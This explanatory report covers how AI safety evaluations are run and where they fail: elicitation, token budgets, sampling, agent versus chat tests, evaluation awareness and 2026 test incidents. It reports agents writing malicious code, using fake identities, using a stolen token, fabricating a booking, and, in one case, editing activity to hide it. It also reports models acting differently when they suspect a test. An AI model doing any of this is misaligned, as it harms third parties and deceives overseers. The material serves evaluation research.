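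Petri helps researchers search widely for unexpected behaviour. Anthropic's Bloom, released two months later, measures a behaviour they have already chosen. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios meant to bring it out, runs them, and has a model judge how strongly it appears in each. The researcher gets examples of the behaviour and a measure of how often it occurred, although that frequency applies only to the scenarios Bloom generated.

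OpenAI reports that AISI used an internal version of Petri to test GPT-6 Astra. In the scenario, Astra had to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Language models simulated all the tool results, so Astra could not reach any real systems. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside the exercise and created fake identities to persuade developers to accept the code.

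This behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An evaluator who wrote only one version of the instructions would have found a rate of either 12% or 0.4%, depending on the version. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

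### Tests closer to real use

OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks because its models were scoring close to the maximum on older safety tests. The benchmarks contain conversations representative of difficult cases from real use. OpenAI runs the model without its usual outside safeguards and checks whether its responses and actions comply with the company's safety policies.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, because it chose cases that its existing models were handling poorly. For the same reason, a new model with different weaknesses would tend to score higher than those models even if it were no safer overall.

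OpenAI's deployment simulation gets closer to ordinary use. The company took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had the model being tested produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools and could run code in a rebuilt copy of the workspace. A monitor then read the tested model's reasoning and graded any misconduct from 0 to 4.

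GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the flags were independent, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Neither model received a level-4 flag. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such flags is about one in 18,000 tasks. That limit doesn't cover misconduct the monitor would miss, and it applies only to tasks like those of OpenAI's employees. The models also produced only the last turn of each task, so the test didn't measure how either would behave after making all the earlier decisions itself.

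To check realism, OpenAI showed another model pairs of real and simulated trajectories and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. It would have chosen a perfect simulation about half the time, so it could tell them apart, but not easily.

OpenAI also runs agents in simulated workplace software, with and without the confirmation policy that users' agents receive by default. The policy specifies when an agent should stop and ask for approval, for example before a purchase. The table shows the share of runs with a harmful or unauthorised outcome.

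| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Testing without the policy would have more than doubled the measured rate for GPT-5.6 Sol but made little difference for Astra. OpenAI designed the tasks to be tricky, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, so the second column still doesn't estimate how often users will see these outcomes.

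### Getting a model to show what it can do

AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, published in July 2025 to help calibrate risk assessments. The joint exercise is a practical example. Its cybersecurity testers all began with a temperature of 0.7, ten samples per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then varied the temperature, number of attempts, token limit, prompts or tools.

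One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other's accuracy hardly changed. Using the same temperature for both could therefore have put one at a disadvantage. AISI recommends trying several settings on a few representative tasks and choosing the best for each model before running the full test.

Safety training can also hide a model's capabilities by making it refuse questions. When OpenAI tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it reports one score that counts refusals as failures and another that counts them as successes. It compares both with an indicative threshold, usually based on expert performance.

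| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on lab knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the test of hands-on knowledge, whether Astra is above the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. Its scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers out of 60 questions. Counting every refusal as a success is generous, since Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong. SecureBio, an outside group that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the threshold.

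OpenAI also tests versions of its models trained to help even with dangerous requests. Testers can use such a version to measure the model's knowledge directly, as long as the extra training hasn't otherwise changed its abilities. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the helpful version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one (0.35 versus 0.40), so OpenAI reported the higher figure.

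### Reporting several budgets

AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and reports how their reach and reliability change with the budget. It is also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the budget until a model's reach stops rising. For example, if a model could solve 40 tasks with 1 million tokens, 55 with 10 million and 56 with 50 million, a test at 10 million would miss only one of the 56 tasks, while a test at 1 million would miss 16.

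The smallest token budget that gives informative results can quickly go out of date. For the two open models in the joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because one stopped early and the other used the extra tokens unproductively. In March 2026, however, AISI reported that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Evaluators would therefore need to recheck the minimum for each generation of models.

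OpenAI plots several of GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity results against the number of output tokens. On ExploitGym, it limits tokens but not time, and a separate agent checks that each successful attack used the intended vulnerability. On SRE-Bench, where models work out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI reports pass@4 and counts the tokens from all four attempts. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks on that measure with about a quarter of the tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol used to solve 68.7%.

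OpenAI describes the budget for its most demanding cyber tests in hours and numbers of agents. Experts gave Astra a target, up to 64 helper agents and the highest reasoning setting, but didn't suggest how to proceed. In 29 hours, it broke into a version of a web browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Someone repeating this test would know roughly how to set it up, but couldn't directly convert these figures into tokens or money.

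Sometimes the main uncertainty is how much a model remembers, rather than its reasoning budget. On ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine, Astra got the full score even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI suspects that part of this score came from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built another version with flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

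### Deciding when to stop sampling

Testing at several budgets costs more, so evaluators have a reason to avoid unnecessary repeats. The number of independent trials needed for a pass rate *p*, with a 95% margin of error of ±*w*, is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

To estimate a model's pass rate to within three percentage points, an evaluator needs about 1,070 trials if the model passes half the time, but only about 200 if it passes 95% of the time. Giving every model the same number of trials would waste many of them on the more reliable models.

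AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that adjusts the number of trials while a test is running. It estimates the uncertainty for each task and for the whole group of tasks. It stops sampling when the estimate is precise enough or when the uncertainty has stopped changing. Otherwise, it runs all the planned trials.

Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, since a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. Optstop therefore requires more data before stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Evaluators can first try it on finished results, or run it alongside a full test to see what stopping early would have saved.

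*Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper, reports that optstop removed 57% to 97% of the 2,000 trials in a test with 200 questions and ten repeats. A test with fewer planned repeats would save less. AISI found that stopping early did not affect the score estimates. The experiments used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, so they are weaker evidence about long agent tasks. Optstop also can't detect whether the token budget is large enough, so a model that runs out of tokens on every attempt will score zero with very little statistical uncertainty.

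### Which budget should a safety decision use?

Developers often delay a release or add safeguards when a model's dangerous capabilities reach a set threshold. Noam Brown, who argues for plotting performance against compute, has pointed out a gap in this system. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* quotes him asking, if capability depends on inference compute, "at what inference budget should safety evaluations be run?"

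In a published chart, GPT-5.6 Sol's score was still rising at the largest token budget shown. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* argues that with more tokens, Sol could have matched or beaten Claude Mythos 5. It also raises the suspicion that a developer could test a model at a small budget to make it look less dangerous. A curve that is still rising at its last point shows that the model hasn't reached its limit, but not why the developer chose that budget.

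OpenAI has partly answered Brown. Its GPT-5.6 preview card shows how performance changes with reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. A web summary titled *GPT-5.5 system card* reports that OpenAI separately evaluates GPT-5.5's Pro setting, which uses parallel compute, in certain cases. OpenAI says its results for GPT-6 Astra are a lower bound and that longer runs or other scaffolds could reveal more capability.

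These changes make the effect of compute easier to see, but a curve doesn't show which point on it should count towards a threshold. The choice matters most when a model appears to be below the threshold, since its score is only a lower bound. Astra solved about 78% of 41 debugging problems from OpenAI's own research, below the company's indicative threshold for a high capability to improve AI. If more tokens or attempts raised that score, Astra could cross the threshold.

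Using the largest possible budget for every decision would also be hard to justify, because few attackers could afford it. A developer could instead choose a budget that a realistic attacker could afford, and allow for prices falling while the model is in use.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they assess serious risks, and mentions inference compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as things to adjust.

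The chapter sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Where misuse is a risk, developers should match what realistic attackers could get out of the model. They should also match the conditions in which they expect people to use it, including its scaffold and tools. If a developer expects hospitals to use a model as a records agent, a chat test alone would not meet the second standard. But the chapter sets no token budget, so developers and regulators can still disagree about how many tokens a realistic attacker would use.

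Other rules depend on training compute. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. Neither figure includes the compute used when people run the model. A model below the threshold could therefore become more capable with more inference compute and still fall outside the rule.

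Ruiloba Portilla (2026) argues in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that these thresholds are still useful. In published benchmark results, scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference, although the ratio between these two token counts is only 14.

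The evidence that scores level off is weaker than it looks, because the main curves average the ten best models at each number of tokens. Those models differ from point to point, so a flat curve doesn't show that any one model has stopped improving. Most of the benchmarks are also sets of questions, whereas AISI saw gains up to tens of millions of tokens on long agent tasks. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the relationship could change and recommends that training thresholds allow for the capability that inference compute can add.

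## What do richer evaluations get wrong, and when is a single prompt enough?

Tests with tools, simulated users and long tasks introduce errors that single-prompt tests don't have. In 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea ran the same agent on the same six tasks. The agent was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs with one institute's software and 35% with the other's. Richer tests also cost more, usually cover fewer tasks, and can affect people outside the test. Single-prompt tests are still useful for measuring knowledge, finding harmful answers and checking whether an update has changed a model, but they are a poor guide to how safely a model will act with tools.

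### A precise answer to a different question

One can argue that single-prompt tests are often more accurate in practice than agent tests, even for evaluating agents. A chat score may be off by a few points because chat differs from tool use, but an agent test with only a dozen tasks may be off by much more through chance alone.

Suppose an agent test has *T* tasks and the evaluator runs each one *R* times. The variance of the average score is

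$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{TR}$$

where σ_b measures how much the success rate differs between tasks and σ_w how much results differ between runs of one task. Take an agent that succeeds half the time overall, with a standard deviation of 35 points between tasks. With 12 tasks and one run of each, the 95% margin of error is about ±28 points. Ten runs of each task reduce it to ±21, and even unlimited runs only reduce it to ±20. Running 500 different tasks once each gives ±4. With MMLU's 15,908 questions, the margin is less than one point.

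The chat test will usually be closer to the truth than the 12-task test if the chat score differs from the true agent score by 5 points, but much further away if it differs by 30. Gupta and colleagues found a gap nearly that large for Qwen3-14B, which failed to refuse 25% of harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on 54% of them with tools. An evaluator can't tell from the chat score how large this gap is, and adding more chat prompts won't shrink it. With the agent test, the evaluator can at least estimate the margin of error and reduce it by adding tasks.

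More tasks cost more money, however. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 agent runs, or a little under $2 each. At the $10 average that AISI reported for cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens, running 500 tasks ten times each would cost $50,000 per model. Few developers could pay that for every new version of a model, but developers can rerun a few thousand short prompts.

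### Simulated users that invent facts

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes what went wrong in the joint test by Singapore and Korea. Each institute wrote six of the 12 tasks and built its own software to run all 12. Both used the same three agents and scoring criteria, and one other model played the user and judged the runs.

In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began acting as the assistant. For example, an agent reported that it had scheduled a meeting and emailed the attendees, and the user then offered to find the meeting notes and do the job itself. Most of these runs recovered within a few turns, and the mix-up didn't seem to affect the scores.

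Facts invented by the simulated user could do more damage. One agent trying to book a flight said it had paid but couldn't find the reservation, and asked the user for the details. The simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price, and the agent continued the task with them. In another run, the simulated user offered to book the flight itself instead of giving the agent the information it had asked for. The institutes made such errors less common by giving the simulated user more facts about each task and telling it to stick to them.

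### Judges and software that disagree

People checked a tenth of the runs. They agreed with the judging model on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample (99.3%) and 390 of 408 in Korea's (95.6%). But each run had about 11 criteria and had to meet all of them to count as fully correct and safe, so small error rates add up. If disagreements are independent, the share of runs without any is

$$0.993^{11.3}\approx 92\%,\qquad 0.956^{11.3}\approx 60\%$$

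The actual figure for Singapore was 91.7%. By the same calculation, about 40% of Korea's runs would contain at least one disagreement, although a single disagreement doesn't always change a run's result.

Most disagreements were about how to interpret a criterion. In one task, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues and leave out the secrets they contained. It read only the titles, so it never saw any secrets. The judge gave it credit for safety, while the human reviewer said the safety check didn't apply. The institutes exclude checks that don't apply from the safety score and report how many there were. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, 19% of the safety checks for one agent didn't apply, so the agent's safety score of 80% is based on the remaining 81% of checks.

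The next table shows the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe.

| Agent | Singapore's tasks, Singapore's software | Singapore's tasks, Korea's software | Korea's tasks, Singapore's software | Korea's tasks, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues see the differences as a sign of how hard agent tests are to reproduce. The table is somewhat more encouraging. Agent B came first in every column, and five of the six pairs of scores were within 5 points of each other. But the sixth pair differed by 23 points, which neither institute could have discovered by running only its own software.

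### Faulty tasks and graders

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues published a checklist for agent tests in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It covers whether only an agent with the relevant ability can solve a task, and whether the grader's verdict matches real success. In some of tau-bench's airline tasks, the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged, so the grader could pass an agent that did nothing. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that faults in tasks and graders could make an agent's measured performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

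Human review doesn't catch every fault. Reviewers had checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but when OpenAI audited 138 of them in early 2026, it found serious problems with the tests or task descriptions in 59.4% of those 138. OpenAI had picked tasks that its models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

Single-prompt tests contain mistakes too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimated in 2024 that 6.49% of MMLU's questions had errors. These are easier to find and fix than errors in agent tasks, because a specialist can check a multiple-choice question in minutes. Checking an agent task means examining its files, tools and grader, and often reading several long runs.

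### Does the model notice the test?

Evaluation awareness can make a test misleading if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test, and *b* the share of real uses in which it wrongly believes this. If it misbehaves at a rate of *m*₁ when it believes it is in a test and *m*₀ when it doesn't, then the difference between the real rate and the test rate is

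$$r_{\mathrm{real}}-r_{\mathrm{test}}=(a-b)(m_0-m_1)$$

Suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of test runs and 10% of real uses, and misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. It will then misbehave in 5.2% of test runs but 9.2% of real uses. The two rates would match if the model suspected tests equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion didn't affect its behavior. This calculation assumes that nothing else differs between the test and real use.

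*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was an early measurement of how well models recognise tests. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people recognised tests more easily in agent transcripts than in chats. One likely reason is that a simulated workplace has many invented names, files and dates, any of which can look wrong, while a short prompt gives few clues.

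This is a disadvantage of agent simulations, although asking a model whether it is in a test may make it look for clues it would otherwise ignore. Recognizing a test can also change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated, with evidence that this awareness caused part of the drop.

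The 2026 evidence is mixed. In the test by Singapore and Korea, agents rarely said they were in a simulation, and did so only in the flight-booking task. Suspicion made one agent's work worse. When it couldn't open the booking site, it decided it was in a demo, made up a reservation and added the flights to the calendar. Counting such statements misses any model that notices a test without saying so.

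Replaying real tasks may make tests harder to recognise. A model comparing finished transcripts had difficulty telling OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks from real ones, but this doesn't directly show whether an agent would notice the simulation while working in it.

### Tests that reached real people

Some models have made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the agents could do.

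The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, AISI identified 19 actions that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

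The figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Errors in the instructions also led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although others broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task within them.

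In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports two views of the incident. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says that the agents did what people had set them up to do, and that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures those human decisions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because agents from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes that looked useful. Mitchell's point explains why the test was dangerous, but not why Mythos 5 hid what it had done when someone objected.

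*Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, by noze, reports that Anthropic changed its explanation of similar incidents. In July, the company said that Claude models had attacked real systems during tests mainly because a faulty set-up led them to think the targets were simulated. Its later assessment of four incidents contradicted that explanation. According to the assessment, Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic describes a tendency to disregard such evidence and a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

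If a model often mistakes real situations for tests, and acts more recklessly when it does, its behavior in a test may match its behavior elsewhere or be worse. But when a model says it is in a simulation, that may be an excuse rather than a belief, and AISI found mixed evidence about what the agents in its test believed.

Other tests have gone wrong in similar ways:

- CyberScoop reports that a configuration error on 29 July gave OpenAI models internet access during a test by the security company Irregular. They attacked a real website that they took to be part of the exercise.
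- Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October during another organisation's alignment test. Agents probed Epoch AI's site for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data.
- Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists attempts by several models to get past website restrictions during public benchmark runs. The investigators did not establish that any had succeeded.

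AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. AISI had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them.

Cutting off all internet access would be safer but less realistic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet. Evaluators can instead simulate the results of every action, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, but the agent may then suspect that it is being tested.

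A single-prompt test can't cause this kind of incident, since nothing acts on the model's answer, but it couldn't have revealed the behaviour either. AISI had given the agents an authorised exercise, so they had no harmful request to refuse, and the problem was how they tried to complete the exercise.

### What a single-prompt score can predict

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that a score can be used to make statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set. A model that correctly answers 60% of a random sample of exam questions should correctly answer about 60% of the rest. It is less clear how far the ability carries over to other kinds of tasks.

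For capability, it often carries over fairly well, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues described the method in 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\mathrm{score}_{mb}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

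where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The method works only if one number per model accounts for much of the variation in scores.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tested more directly whether simple benchmarks predict agent performance. It used models' scores on standard benchmarks without tools to predict accurately how well stronger models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tasks. The models it studied date from before developers trained heavily for tool use, so the relationship may be weaker now. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that the clearest pattern in benchmark scores, after general capability, was that some models, especially Claude models, were relatively strong at agent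 tasks and weak at vision and mathematics.

A high correlation across all models can also be of little help in choosing between a few similar ones. If two tests have a correlation of *r* across all models, and the models on a shortlist have a spread of scores *u* times as wide on the first test, the expected correlation within the shortlist is

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If single-prompt scores have a correlation of 0.95 with richer evaluations across many models, the correlation falls to about 0.52 on a shortlist whose scores are a fifth as spread out. A single-prompt score can therefore separate a weak model from a leading one but still be a poor way to choose between two leading ones. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus swapped ranks on SWE-bench when they got tools.

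There is less reason to expect chat scores to predict how safely a model acts. Calculated from Gupta and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between how often the five models refused harmful requests in chat and how often they avoided unsafe tool calls is about −0.1, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Five models are too few to rule out a relationship in general, but these chat scores would not have helped anyone pick the safest agent.

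A short test that includes tools may be a good compromise. For most of the models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, refusals in a single exchange with tools predicted refusals in longer runs fairly well. Such a test costs little more than a chat test, but it can't show what a model will do after it finds something unexpected in a file or runs into an obstacle partway through a task.

### Screening and regression checks

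Cheap tests can help evaluators decide which expensive ones to run. AISI says a common way to assess capabilities quickly is to ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. If a model scores poorly on virology questions, for instance, an evaluator might check that refusals or formatting errors didn't cause the low score, then postpone a costly laboratory-planning test.

In safety testing, a harmful answer to a single prompt is enough to show a problem, but a refusal isn't enough to justify skipping the agent test. Testing Qwen3-14B with tools only on the harmful requests it didn't refuse in chat would have found about 59 of its 209 unsafe cases, or 28%.

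Single-prompt tests are particularly well suited to regression checks, in which a developer runs the same prompts on the old and new versions of a model to see whether an update has made anything worse. Let *b* be the number of prompts that only the new version fails, *c* the number that only the old version fails, and *N* the total. The change in the failure rate and its standard error are

$$\Delta=\frac{b-c}{N},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

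Suppose a model's old version fails 40 of 1,000 prompts and its new version fails 55 of the same prompts, with 25 new failures and 10 old ones fixed. The failure rate has risen by 1.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of ±1.2, so the rise is probably real. If the developer had used a different set of 1,000 prompts for each version, the margin would have been ±1.9, and the same rise could easily have been due to chance.

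In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, up to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed between identical runs, so 35 changes among 1,000 prompts would not be unusual even without an update. But random changes should go in both directions about equally, so a split of 25 to 10 is unlikely to be chance. A developer can confirm this by running each version several times. A regression check can also miss a change that appears only when the model has tools.

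### A refusal index from December 2026

Refusal tests are still widely used. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index, launched on 1 December with results for 56 models. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when prompts use common techniques for getting round refusals. The overall score averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects, with more weight on the refusals. A model that refuses everything can't get the top score.

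Artificial Analysis calls the index a starting point and limits it to harms that almost everyone condemns. The first version covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The company leaves malicious tool calls, data protection, deception, sycophancy and bias for later versions. Its announcement cites recent incidents in which models pursued goals persistently and caused harmful side effects, but a refusal rate doesn't measure that behaviour.

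The index also compares proprietary models, which Artificial Analysis tests through their developers' own services, with open models, which it runs itself without safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined attacker could use, since anyone can download an open model and run it without classifiers. But a gap between a proprietary model and an open one may come partly from the developer's classifiers rather than the model's training.

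Within those limits, the index is useful to a company choosing a chat assistant that has no tools and needs to refuse clearly dangerous requests without turning away ordinary users. A hospital choosing a model for its records agent would need separate tests of how the model handles patient data and uses its tools.
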